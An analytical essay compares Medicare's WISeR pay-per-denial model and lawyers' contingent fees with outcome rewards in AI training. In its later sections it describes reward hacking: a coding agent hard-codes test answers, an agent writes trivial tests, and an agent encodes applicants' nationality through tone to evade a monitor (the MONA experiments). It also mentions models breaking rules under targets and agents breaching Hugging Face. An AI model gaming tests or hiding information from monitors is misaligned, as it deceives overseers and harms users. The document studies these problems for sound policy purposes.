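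The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, sets out the rules in its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025). A doctor who plans one of the treatments can send the patient's records to the company assigned to that state, which checks them against Medicare's existing coverage rules. The company's AI may approve a request on its own, but a human clinician must review every denial. The doctor can resubmit a denied request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician. If the doctor treats the patient without asking first, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

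CMS argues that WISeR is needed because about a quarter of American health spending is wasteful, and because Medicare pays doctors for each service, which rewards them for providing more. This is a fair point, since a doctor who recommends a $5,000 treatment may earn more if the patient agrees. But WISeR gives the reviewer a stake in denying the treatment, so the doctor and the reviewer both have something to gain from what they decide about the patient's care.

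The companies earn a share of what Medicare avoids spending. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the payment for denying a request for advance approval depends on four numbers. Based on CMS's description, we can write it as

payment = B × (1 − d) × r × q

where B is the average amount Medicare spends on that treatment in the region. The discount d allows for claims that Medicare would have refused anyway. If its regular contractors used to refuse 3% of them, d is 3%. The company's rate is r, and q is a quality adjustment that falls if its decisions are inaccurate or late. An approval earns nothing.

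CMS pays only once for repeated denials of the same treatment to the same patient. It doesn't pay if the reviewing company later approves the request, and it takes the money back if an appeal succeeds. It also audits decisions and can withhold payments from the company or remove it from the program.

### What a denial is worth

Suppose a company's rate is 10% and the treatment costs $5,000, ignoring the discount and the quality adjustment. (CMS's summary of the payment method doesn't give the actual rate.) The company earns $500 if it denies the treatment and nothing if it approves it. If half of such denials are later reversed and the company repays the money, it still earns an average of $250 per denial.

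Taking back the payment therefore doesn't make a wrong denial less profitable than an approval, but the company's costs might. It has to pay for clinicians' time on every denial and every resubmission, and if those cost $300 on average, it would lose $50 by issuing the denial. CMS relies on this when it says that paying only once encourages companies to get the first decision right. The argument only works if the doctor keeps resubmitting rather than giving up after one refusal.

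Appeals are hard to use because a doctor can't formally appeal a refusal of advance approval. The patient must first have the treatment, and the appeal can begin only after Medicare refuses the claim. The doctor must warn the patient beforehand that Medicare probably won't pay, so a patient who goes ahead risks owing the $5,000. Suppose patients appeal one wrong denial in ten and win three-quarters of those appeals. Then 92.5% of wrong denials stand, and the company gains an average of $462.50 per wrong denial. To remove that gain through appeals alone, CMS would have to fine the company more than $6,000 for each reversal.

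The quality adjustment could be a stronger deterrent because it applies to all of a company's payments. If a company earns $5 million from correct denials and adds 500 wrong ones at $462.50 each, it gains about $231,000. A 10% cut in its total pay would cost it about $523,000, so the wrong denials would be unprofitable if the chance of the cut were above 44%. The actual effect depends on how many wrong denials the audits find and how much CMS then deducts.

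Requiring a clinician to review each denial protects patients against software errors, but the clinician works for the company that profits from the denial. The Texas ethics committee that disqualified a tax company's salaried appraiser would see the same problem.

In *Schweiker v. McClure* (1982), the Supreme Court let private insurance companies choose the officers who gave final rulings on disputed Medicare claims for doctors' services. It reasoned that the companies paid these claims with federal money, so they gained nothing by refusing them. A WISeR company does gain from refusals, but they can be appealed, first to Medicare's regular contractors. *Ward* suggests that a neutral appeal may not make up for the first decision-maker's financial stake, although due process demands more of a trial than of a decision about insurance coverage.

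WISeR's incentive to refuse treatment is weaker than the one many patients already face under Medicare Advantage. Private insurers in that program receive a fixed sum for each member and pay for the care themselves, so an insurer that refuses a $5,000 treatment saves the whole $5,000. But people choose a Medicare Advantage plan and can leave it. WISeR applies to people in traditional Medicare, some of whom chose it to avoid this kind of review, and they can't choose the company that reviews their treatment.

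### WISeR's first year

The best evidence so far is a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, published in *JAMA* in October 2026, that used electronic health records to compare the six pilot states with the rest of the country. According to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026), patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer steroid injections than expected in the first six months. Use of the other targeted treatments fell by nearly 20%. Both gaps narrowed after the first three months.

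WISeR probably caused the decline, since *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports no significant change in the use of services that CMS had planned to include but then left out. But the study can't show whether patients lost wasteful or necessary treatments, and a company that denied too many requests would also produce a decline.

The study also does not show that paying the reviewers by results made any difference. Medicare had already required advance approval for some outpatient procedures, using reviewers whose costs it reimburses. CMS reports that half-yearly spending on five of these procedures, including eyelid surgery and Botox injections, fell from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million in late 2023. This suggests that advance approval can reduce spending without a bonus for denials. However, the bonus means that CMS does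 not pay companies that save it nothing.

Figures on denials are incomplete. *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) reports that a lawsuit revealed 5,944 denials and an 83-day wait, but a count of denials doesn't give the rate. Some payments were also refused for purely clerical reasons. *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* (PYMNTS), citing Washington Post Intelligence, reports that doctors in Arizona were refused payment for approved requests because they lacked a tracking number, which Medicare often assigned only days later.

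Appeal figures for WISeR don't seem to be public. OPB's *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (2026) reports that in Medicare Advantage, more than 75% of appealed denials are overturned. That rate is weak evidence about the denials nobody appeals, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, brought the lawsuit to obtain CMS's records. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026), written for the group, says the records show widespread delays and denials, "operational chaos" and reports of harm to patients. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson) describes letters in a later batch of records, which CMS had sent to four of the six companies. In February, Genzeon in New Jersey had 459 cases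 waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although it was supposed to decide within three. Ohio's contractor, Innovaccer, missed an extended deadline for opening its online portal. Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter, in Arizona, blamed a short start-up period.

Delays have been hard on patients. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, describes an Oklahoma rancher who spent 10 hours on the road to get one back injection because he didn't learn of the new rule until he reached the clinic. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved. But delays are poor evidence that the payment method corrupts decisions, because a company earns nothing from a request it hasn't decided. CMS's letter to Virtix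 Health, the Washington contractor, is more relevant. In it, CMS cited "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether the company was following CMS's guidance, though the letter doesn't establish that Virtix denied necessary care.

Attempts in Congress to stop the program have not succeeded. In May, the Government Accountability Office found that CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress before it took effect. The House Appropriations Committee approved a ban on funding the program in June, but the bill stalled. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. In early December, the program was still running under a temporary spending law due to expire on December 11.

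### The company's incentive and the model's reward

In WISeR, the payment for denying care goes to the company, not to its AI model. The payment doesn't show how the company trained the model, just as a price of 99 cents per resolved conversation doesn't show how a customer-service model was trained. EFF has said that little is known about how the WISeR algorithms work or what data they rely on. Nobody has shown that any of the companies rewarded a model for denials.

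The AI may not have much influence. Virtix told The Spokesman-Review that it uses AI only to approve requests and that clinicians make every denial. An unnamed engineer quoted in Think Global Health's *AI Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans* claimed that the software resembles older text-analysis tools and that CMS employees make the final decisions. The claim about CMS employees is hard to reconcile with the Government Accountability Office's finding that WISeR effectively transfers decision-making authority to the companies.

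A model that can only approve requests can still affect how many the company denies, because whatever it doesn't approve goes to a clinician. If a company trained its model to match coverage decisions confirmed by independent auditors, the model could be accurate even though the company profits from denials. If the company instead rewarded the model whenever a request earned the company a payment from CMS, the model would learn to withhold approval when a denial was likely to stand, for example when the patient's doctor rarely resubmits requests.

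The company could also get more denials without retraining the model, by raising the confidence threshold for approving a request. Suppose this sends another 100 requests to clinicians, who deny 20 of them. At $500 per denial, the company earns up to $10,000, less the cost of the reviews. All 20 denials would comply with the rule that a clinician must review them.

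## Which AI deployments share these features

When one of WISeR's denials stands, the company earns money but its software doesn't. A lawyer on a contingent fee both gives the advice and collects the money, so the fee rules never had to separate the two roles. With AI, we have to separate them. A lawyer's fee also differs from a model's reward in other ways that limit the comparison.

### How a reward differs from a fee

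A contingent fee tempts a lawyer whose character is already formed, and if a court voids the fee, the temptation ends and the lawyer is much the same as before. Outcome reward helps form a model's dispositions, which remain after the reward stops. A vendor that switches from charging per resolution to charging a flat subscription still has the same model. Any AI equivalent of the fee ban would therefore have to apply earlier, while the developer is choosing training tasks and checkers and before anyone knows which users the model will advise. Developers can also use reward to encourage honesty, which a fee can't instill in a dishonest lawyer. OpenAI, for example, rewarded GPT-5 for admitting failure.

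A model also has no income. Pay for performance works on people because they want money, and *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) argues that it doesn't carry over readily to AI agents. Kolt quotes Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey's remark that robots "don't necessarily care about money". He also cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who points out that a program built to care about its own resources would have the conflict of interest that the law tries to prevent.

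Kolt adds that AI agents often fail through incompetence where a human agent would fail through disloyalty. His example is a customer service agent that gives wrong information about company policies because the situation is unfamiliar. This view was reasonable in January 2025, but it fits later tests less well. GPT-5.5, for example, identified as unethical most of the rule violations it had committed under performance targets. Training can make a model more likely to act against a user's interests even if the model wants nothing for itself.

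Lawyers also have a sense of honor. Lushing thinks discussions of criminal contingent fees overlook how intensely litigators want the best result their skills can achieve. In his view, a lawyer who would sacrifice a client for a contingent fee is a danger under any fee. He cites *Winkler*, in which the New York Court of Appeals said that most lawyers avoid the conflicts in hourly and lump-sum fees by doing their duty honorably. Lushing extends that point to contingent fees, which the court condemned in the same opinion.

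Developers try to give models something comparable to a lawyer's honor by training them to be honest and to respect rules, but outcome rewards adjust the same parameters that store these values. A lawyer's honor comes from upbringing, colleagues and years of practice, and one fee is unlikely to change it much. A reward for breaking rules can both give a model an incentive to break them and weaken its trained restraint, as happened in Anthropic's experiment on cheating at coding tasks. Trained values also may not hold in every setting. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, kept to the rules under performance targets but not always in security tests.

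Reputation restrains the vendor but not the model. A lawyer known for betraying clients loses referrals and may lose his license. A model has no career to lose, but its developer can withdraw it if someone notices the problem, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

### One bias, repeated and measurable

The biases of different lawyers partly cancel out, since some fees reward pleas and others reward trials, and a client who distrusts one lawyer can ask another. A developer can deploy many copies of a single AI model, and they all share its biases, so a second opinion from the same model won't help. If a million people follow an adviser that undervalues their claims by an average of $200, they lose $200 million in total.

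A researcher can give a model the same file twice with one fact changed, and the model will have no memory of the first reading. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The versions differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and in whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026) ran a large experiment on prosecutorial bias in AI legal analysis. The question is urgent because companies already sell prosecutors software that drafts possible charges, and defendants don't choose it.

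Such tests can find small biases. Suppose an AI adviser recommends settling in about half of all cases, and a researcher wants to know whether a new reward has shifted that rate by two percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5% significance level, she needs about 9,800 runs from each version of the model, before and after the change. A model can produce these 19,600 runs quickly, but a lawyer who advises on 50 offers a year would need almost 400 years to cover as many. The lawyer would also remember earlier cases, which could affect later advice.

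Lushing concedes that all statements about criminal contingent fees, including his own, are "necessarily speculative" because nobody has the data. AI developers can get comparable data. Outsiders can measure a public model's bias, but they can't tell whether a particular reward caused it unless the developer also lets them test a version trained without that reward.

### Agency law and the duty of loyalty

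Legal scholars have mostly approached AI agents through agency law, under which a person who acts on someone else's behalf must act loyally for their benefit. Kolt uses the example of a user who tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail platform in a few months, starting with $100,000. The instruction doesn't specify which platform to use, which customers to target or how to sell to them. A human agent would have to interpret the instruction reasonably and sometimes ask for clarification. Kolt suggests that a duty of loyalty could fill such gaps. Under one version, an AI agent would be presumed disloyal until it explains how its actions serve the user.

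*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) argues that applying agency law directly to software isn't the best approach, and instead treats the law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) warns of one such harm, which is that a company deploying an agent can give it secret instructions that conflict with the user's, such as telling a shopping assistant to favor the products with the highest margins. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reviews a proposal for "Law-Following AIs" that would refuse illegal orders even from their own principals. Such an AI would refuse to forge records, but it could still give slanted advice as long as the advice was lawful.

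Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, places the duty on the developer, because the developer controls how an assistant behaves and users come to rely on that control. In his view, optimizing signals that track users' benefit creates no conflict. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect substitute for those signals, so relying on them is at first a question of competence. Engagement measures tied to revenue create a conflict of interest, and Lange considers acting under it a breach even if no user is harmed. He compares it to a trustee investing trust money in her own venture, which happens to succeed. The Supreme Court took a similar view of the Ohio mayor's fee.

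Lange also notes that conflicts of interest are harder to fix in AI than in human advice, because a financial adviser's commission is separate from the advice, while a commercial assistant may be trained to optimize the engagement measure itself. He thinks developers should separate the engagement measure from the training or, if they can't, stop the conflicted activity. His argument covers only assistants that people return to and rely on over time, and doesn't necessarily cover models that users run on their own computers.

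Concern about loyalty explains only some of the fee rules. Courts fear an expert witness who is completely loyal to the plaintiff, and a WISeR company might loyally serve the agency that pays it by refusing too many treatments. In both cases the harm falls on someone other than the principal. A test for AI deployments therefore has to cover more than loyalty to the user.

### Five questions to ask of a deployment

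Each of the legal explanations can be turned into a question about an AI system:

- Does one result earn everything while the user's stakes are graded? A lawyer paid only for an acquittal has no financial reason to value a good plea bargain.
- Can the agent change what the user wants? A divorce lawyer can talk a client out of reconciling, and the client may later be glad.
- Do others rely on its output as evidence? A juror who can't test an engineer's reasoning has to trust that he believes it.
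- Can it win by improper means that nobody detects? Cheating pays when it raises the chance of winning and the risk of getting caught is small.
- Does it decide about people who did not choose it? A defendant can't turn down the mayor who profits from convicting him.

A yes answer matters only if training, a run-time target or a price also rewards the result. In the table, "evidence" means someone has measured the problem in AI models or in the companies that sell them, and "analogy" means the verdict is based on the legal reasoning.

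| Deployment | Reasons for concern | Where the concern lies | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-writing agent | Few. A useful partial proof may score nothing, and a badly written formal statement can let a worthless proof pass. | Training reward | Evidence |
| Coding agent | Partial repairs have value but may score nothing. The agent can pass tests improperly, and reviewers rely on its report. | Training reward, then run-time target | Evidence |
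| Plea or settlement adviser | The middle outcomes matter most. The user can't check the odds, and the adviser can change how much risk the user will accept. | Training reward and outcome pricing | Analogy |
| Medical triage agent | Staff rely on its ratings, patients rarely choose it, and its mistakes may surface at another hospital. | Run-time target and outcome pricing | Mostly analogy |
| Sales or companion agent | It can change what the user wants, and a misled user may never complain. | All three | Evidence for training and targets; analogy for pricing |
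| AI that evaluates other AIs | Developers rely on its scores as evidence, and it may favor answers written in its own style. | Training reward | Evidence of bias; analogy for the effect of rewarding it |
| Benefits reviewer | Patients did not choose it, and a wrong denial that nobody appeals looks like a correct one. | Outcome pricing | Evidence for the company's incentive; analogy for the model |

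The proof-writing agent raises the least concern because a checker verifies its result and a mathematician can read the statement being proved. An equally capable model would raise more concern as a settlement adviser, so the difference has little to do with ability.

An agent that triages patients can meet a target without falsifying anything. Suppose a hospital tells its agent to keep waits for urgent patients under 30 minutes. One day 40 patients need urgent care, and the staff can see only 30 of them in time. The agent can meet the target by rating the other ten as less urgent. The records will look fine because the agent decides who counts as urgent, much as Intercom's Fin decides which sales prospects count as qualified. The closest evidence is the benchmark by Li and colleagues, which has many medical scenarios, but falsifying clinical trial data is a different task from ranking patients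 in a waiting room.

A sales agent can influence buyers even without a sales target. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original. The summaries framed the reviews more positively. If a developer rewards the agent for sales, training will favor whatever framing sells most.

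An AI evaluator can be lenient even when it has no stake in the outcome. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) had GPT-4o mark AI-written answers to the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. GPT-4o gave higher marks than the official examiners throughout. It roughly agreed with them on style but missed many of the legal and logical weaknesses they found. GPT-4o is an old model now, though Epoch AI found a related bias in models from late 2026. Training on such marks would reward weak arguments written in good prose.

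### When a price can depend on the result

Outcome pricing raises a further question, which is whether anyone can tell what the agent achieved. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos (2026), in *Pricing Consulting Services in the Age of Agentic AI*, apply the economics of contracts to consultants who use or sell AI. They say a contract should balance payment for outcomes against payment for inputs, such as hours, according to how noisy each signal is:

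weight on outcome / weight on inputs = noise in cost signal / noise in outcome signal

Noise here means variance. On the outcome side, it comes from poor measurement, which better records can fix, and from attribution, the difficulty of telling how much of a result the agent caused.

Suppose the noise in a sales agent's results is 4 units, of which 1 comes from measurement and 3 from attribution, because advertising, prices and competitors also affect sales. If the noise in the cost signal is 2, outcomes should get half as much weight as inputs. Perfect sales records would remove the measurement noise, but would raise this ratio only to two-thirds. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos conclude that where attribution is difficult, mixed contracts will persist rather than give way to pure outcome pricing.

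This is a good test of whether a price will motivate the vendor, but not of whether the price is safe. A benefits reviewer might pass easily, since the payer can count denials and trace each one to the company that issued it. The framework considers what a client and a consultant can observe, so it leaves out the patient.

### A coding agent scored on tests

Suppose a developer is training an agent on the task of repairing the code that calculates sales tax for an online shop. An attempt scores 1 if the code passes all twenty tests and 0 otherwise. In one of its eight attempts, the agent writes code that recognizes the twenty test orders and returns the expected tax for each, without fixing the calculation.

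| Attempts | Score | Weight in the update |
|---|---|---|
| Two full repairs | 1 | +0.625 |
| One that recognizes the test orders | 1 | +0.625 |
| Three partial repairs, honestly reported | 0 | −0.375 |
| Two failures reported as successes | 0 | −0.375 |

The average score is 0.375, and each weight is the attempt's score minus that average. The update encourages the cheat as strongly as a full repair and discourages an honest partial repair as strongly as a false report. The shop's owner would rank them very differently, because a partial repair with a clear note is useful to her, while the cheat will charge the wrong tax on almost every real order.

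If one of the tests is faulty, so that no correct repair can pass it, only the cheat scores 1. The average falls to 0.125, the cheat's weight rises to +0.875, and each of the two correct repairs gets −0.125, so training makes correct repairs less likely. The weight on a successful cheat is 1 minus the share of attempts that pass, so a single success pushes the model hardest toward cheating on tasks where honest work seldom succeeds. A developer who wants to improve a model's abilities will choose many difficult tasks, and may not know which are impossible.

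For a coding agent, the main concern is the training reward, though a run-time target can add to it. In Vaid's experiments, a single sentence about which code the system would accept made cheating far more common. Outcome pricing is a smaller concern. A vendor that charges for each accepted change would profit from undetected cheats, but a buyer can run the code again, and no one seems to have measured whether such pricing affects vendors' conduct.

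The other questions matter less here. The agent can do little to change what the owner wants, since she wants the correct tax whatever it tells her. Her customers didn't choose the agent and may pay too much, but they can complain and get a refund.

The evidence for this conclusion includes measured cheating rates for many models. That evidence also counts against treating coding agents like lawyers whose fees depend on an acquittal. A developer can put a faulty test into thousands of tasks and count how often the agent cheats, but nobody can test a lawyer's advice about pleas this way.

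### A settlement adviser scored on money recovered

People already ask chatbots for legal advice. The British law reform charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed 3,287 people between December 2025 and January 2026. Of the 1,428 who had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with it (JUSTICE, *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*). In the United States, *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (Kim, 2026) describes a federal magistrate judge in Colorado who spends most days reading filings from people without lawyers. Many can't afford a lawyer, and others have claims too weak or small to interest one. These people are the most likely to follow an AI's advice about an offer, because they have nobody else to ask.

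Suppose a developer trains an AI adviser by rewarding it according to how much money its users recover. An insurer offers one user, an injured woman, $90,000 to settle. If she goes to trial instead, she has a 60% chance of winning $200,000 and will spend $20,000 on experts and court fees whether she wins or loses.

| | Accept the offer | Win at trial | Lose at trial | Average from trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
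| Money recovered, which is the adviser's score | $90,000 | $200,000 | $0 | $120,000 |
| What she keeps | $90,000 | $180,000 | −$20,000 | $100,000 |

The adviser scores $30,000 more on average if the client goes to trial, but the client gains only $10,000 on average and has a 40% chance of ending up in debt. If she needs the money for an operation, she should probably settle.

The score favors a trial whenever her chance of winning is above 45%, but she doesn't break even on average until it reaches 55%. Between those figures, the adviser does better by sending her to a trial that leaves her worse off on average. If she is cautious enough to want a 75% chance before risking the $90,000, the conflict extends up to 75%.

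An injury lawyer usually has the opposite bias, away from trial, because a trial takes weeks of unpaid work. The model has no unpaid work to avoid, so its score pushes it toward trial, as an acquittal fee pushes a defense lawyer. Someone who expects AI advisers to share the injury lawyer's bias could therefore miss the model's bias toward trial.

Subtracting the woman's costs from the score would close the gap between 45% and 55%, but the score would still leave out her fear of debt and the value of an apology or of getting her old job back. The adviser might also learn to make her bolder, for instance by dwelling on what she deserves. If it also drafts the demand letter, it could raise the offer by exaggerating her injuries, and the insurer might not find out.

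A score that counts only money also ignores delay. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) had AI agents bargain over supply contracts. They reached a deal 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible value before losses from delay, but only 66.2% after them. Ideally rational bargainers would have kept 96.4% after those losses and taken 1.25 rounds on average, compared with about three for the AI agents. An injured person who can't work loses more from delay than most companies do, but the study covered businesses trading goods, so it applies to injury claims only by analogy.

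Outcome pricing could create the opposite bias. If the vendor takes 10% of any settlement but can't collect a share of a verdict, it earns $9,000 when the woman accepts the offer and nothing when she refuses. It then has a reason to instruct the model to be cautious, even though training made the model bold. The two biases might roughly cancel out, but no one could rely on that, and they would change separately whenever the vendor altered its prices or its model.

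Existing evidence about settlement advice mostly concerns competence. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of AI models in legal consultations, includes the case of a Chinese worker who signed a settlement for 4,000 yuan when he left the hospital and later learned that he might have been entitled to much more. He believed the agreement was invalid because the factory had pressured him, but the right approach was to seek its revocation as grossly unfair. One model got the settlement amount wrong and, much like the worker, treated the case as a question of invalidity. This single failure was chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often models go wrong. But an adviser trained on users' ratings would have a reason to adopt a client's theory, even a mistaken one.

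Law firms are using AI on settlements too. Insurance Journal's *The Big Data/AI 'Revolution' Is Driving Up Verdicts, Settlements* (2026) reports that some injury firms test their arguments on online mock juries of up to 1,200 people and use AI to analyze both sides' cases. Insurers say the firms aim to raise awards and settlement demands, but insurers have to pay them, so their complaint is weak evidence that the demands are excessive. Clients in these cases deal with a lawyer rather than directly with the software.

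None of these studies examined an adviser whose training reward depended on money recovered, acquittals or sentences, so the conclusion is based on the arithmetic and on an analogy with lawyers' fees.

A plea adviser's training data would also have a gap. Each defendant either takes an offer or refuses it, so court records never show what the other choice would have brought. A developer might fill the gap with offers that similar defendants accepted. Abrams, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A (Plea) Offer You Can Refuse*, studied rejected offers and found that this method can misjudge the penalty for going to trial, and even get its direction wrong. On average, defendants who rejected their first offer eventually received shorter sentences than they had been offered, and this held even among those convicted at trial.

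This means that an adviser shouldn't treat the choice as one between the first offer and the maximum sentence, because a better offer may follow. It doesn't mean that defendants should refuse every first offer, since those who refused may have had better cases or received worse offers. Abrams and colleagues also found that first offers carried longer sentences for Black defendants, especially those in jail awaiting trial, after allowing for other recorded differences between cases. An adviser that learned from such records which offers are normal could tell a Black defendant that a harsh offer was fair.

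## What can replace payment by results

A better formula for scoring an AI settlement adviser, like a graded fee for a lawyer, can reward only what someone measures. If candor is the most valuable thing an adviser provides, and nobody can measure it, a ban on rewarding the result may work better than any formula.

### When the best bonus is zero

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why with the example of a builder who remodels homes. The owner can see whether he finishes on time but can't measure his courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. A bonus for finishing on time gives him a reason to skimp on these. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this is why such bonuses are rare in home remodeling but common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality. (They mention another plausible explanation, which is that homeowners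 often change the design and so void the deadline.)

A lawyer has the same problem when she divides her time between winning a case and advising the client candidly about whether to fight it. The model assumes that people don't mind working up to a certain point. Say this lawyer will work ten hours for a fixed salary and doesn't care how she divides them. If she spends w hours on winning and c hours on candid advice, the client's benefit is

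$400 × w × c

If the client's benefit depends on the hours his lawyer spends on advice multiplied by the hours she spends on winning, both tasks are essential. He asks for five hours of each and gets a benefit of $10,000. Now he adds a bonus of $50 for each hour's worth of progress toward winning, which he can measure. Each hour she moves from advice to winning earns her another $50 for no extra work, so she moves them all, and his benefit falls to zero. It stays at zero even if the bonus persuades her to work 14 hours. A $1 bonus would have the same effect, so the best contract is the salary alone.

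Most lawyers would be reluctant to stop giving honest advice altogether, and would cut back on it only gradually. For that case, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, in simpler notation, is

b = (W − kA) / (1 + N)

where b is the best bonus per hour of work on winning. W and A are what the client gains from another hour on winning and another hour of advice, and k is how many hours of advice the lawyer drops for each hour she adds to winning. N is zero if the result measures her work perfectly or she doesn't mind risk. It grows as the result depends more on luck and as she dislikes risk more.

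Suppose W is $300, A is $400 and N is zero. If a lawyer gives up half an hour of advice for each extra hour she spends on winning, the best bonus for winning is $100. If she gives up three-quarters of an hour, the best bonus is zero, and if she gives up more than that, the client should pay her less for winning than for losing. If N is 1 instead of zero, the $100 bonus falls to $50.

k can also be negative. Preparing for trial may show the lawyer weaknesses in the case that improve her advice, and then a bonus for winning should be larger than if advice didn't matter. This is a good argument for defenders of acquittal fees, but nobody seems to have measured k for lawyers.

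The case for a salary depends on the lawyer doing a decent amount of work without a bonus. The conduct of the Georgia lawyer with the fixed county contract suggests that some lawyers won't. If the lawyer in the example would work only two hours on salary, the client's benefit would be $400. With the bonus, that benefit would still be zero, so the client would need some other way to get more work out of her.

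A salary has no useful equivalent in training a model. If every attempt gets the same score, each score equals the average, so the update gives every attempt zero weight and the model learns nothing. A developer who gives up outcome reward must replace it or accept a less capable model.

### Disclosure and approval

Lushing would let defense lawyers charge acquittal fees if they disclosed them to the court. The judge could then make sure the client understood the conflict of interest, much as judges explain to defendants pleading guilty the rights their lawyers have presumably already explained. If the lawyer later opposed letting the jury consider a lesser charge, the judge could ask about the fee, which attorney-client privilege doesn't cover, and let the jury consider the charge anyway.

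Lushing compares this to class actions, in which a lawyer sues on behalf of a large group and may collect the fee from the defendant or out of the group's money. The lawyer could be tempted to accept a poor settlement in exchange for a good fee, so a judge has to approve the settlement.

This can prevent the harm, whereas Thelma Simon won her case only after she had left prison. But a judge doesn't hear the lawyer's private advice and, before trial, knows little about the evidence. Lushing concedes that in close cases nobody may argue for the lesser charge, and the judge may not think of it. Judges reviewing class settlements have a similar difficulty, because the lawyers on both sides want the settlement approved and have no reason to point out its faults. Calandrillo and colleagues say disclosure and informed consent are insufficient solutions for civil fees, and argue that clients can't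 reliably judge their lawyer's work.

The counterpart for an AI agent is to have a person approve consequential steps. If an agent does 100 ten-step tasks a day and each step takes a minute to check, checking every step takes almost 17 hours. If only 30 of those steps are hard to undo, such as deleting a shared file or accepting a settlement, checking just those takes half an hour.

The approver often knows only what the agent reports. An approver may agree to delete a large old file because the agent didn't mention that another team is using it. Approval is also a weak safeguard when the agent can change what the user wants, because a user it has persuaded will approve the action.

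Limits on what an agent can do avoid some of these problems. Holmstrom and Milgrom treat constraints as a substitute for incentives, most useful where performance is hard to measure. An employer can let a salesperson on commission run personal errands during the day, since the commission gives her a reason to return to work, but has more reason to restrict a salaried official. An AI agent with no permission to delete other teams' files can't do so to meet a storage target, whatever its training rewarded, but it also can't delete the ones that are obsolete.

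### Paying for the work

An hourly fee pays a lawyer for time worked, whatever the outcome, and process reward similarly scores a model's steps rather than its final result. Both need someone who can tell useful work from useless work. Lushing describes padded hours as common in civil practice, and a model can likewise learn to produce steps that only look useful to the grader.

Even when each step gets a sensible score, an early step can make later ones easier to game. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) studied this with an agent that wrote tests for a program and then the program. The agent earned one reward for writing correct tests and another if its program passed them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that all had the same answer, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem.

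MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary training adjusts the first step to increase the total reward for the whole task,

r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

while MONA adjusts it to increase only

r₁ + A₁

Here r₁ is the immediate reward for the first step, and A₁ is an overseer's estimate of how useful that step will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what actually happens. MONA treats every later step the same way.

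Suppose trivial and thorough tests both score 0.9 for correctness, but the agent's program then passes all of the trivial tests and only 60% of the thorough ones. Ordinary training adds the two scores, so it favors the trivial tests, 1.9 to 1.5. Under MONA, both kinds earn 0.9 at the first step, so even slight approval for thoroughness favors the thorough tests. In the experiment, the MONA agent scored lower than the ordinary one on its own tests, but its programs did better on high-quality tests it hadn't seen.

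In a second experiment, an agent had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Ordinary training taught the agent to convey nationality through its tone without being penalized. It described the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA agent didn't do this, and it made roughly the best decisions possible without knowing nationality.

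The smuggling came back when approval depended on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model finish the task and used its result as the approval score, and the agent learned to influence the copy through tone. The overseer therefore has to judge whether a step looks sensible, not whether it worked. A client reading an hourly bill makes a similar judgment and can be fooled in the same way. MONA doesn't stop a cheat that takes only one step, such as writing the expected answers into a program or flattering a user, and it still gives the agent a reason to win over the overseer.

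MONA also makes systems somewhat less capable. In a 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that top players took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Because of this loss of capability, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of January 2025 and recommended closer monitoring instead. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face eighteen months later, and the trade-off between safety and capability may have changed since the recommendation.

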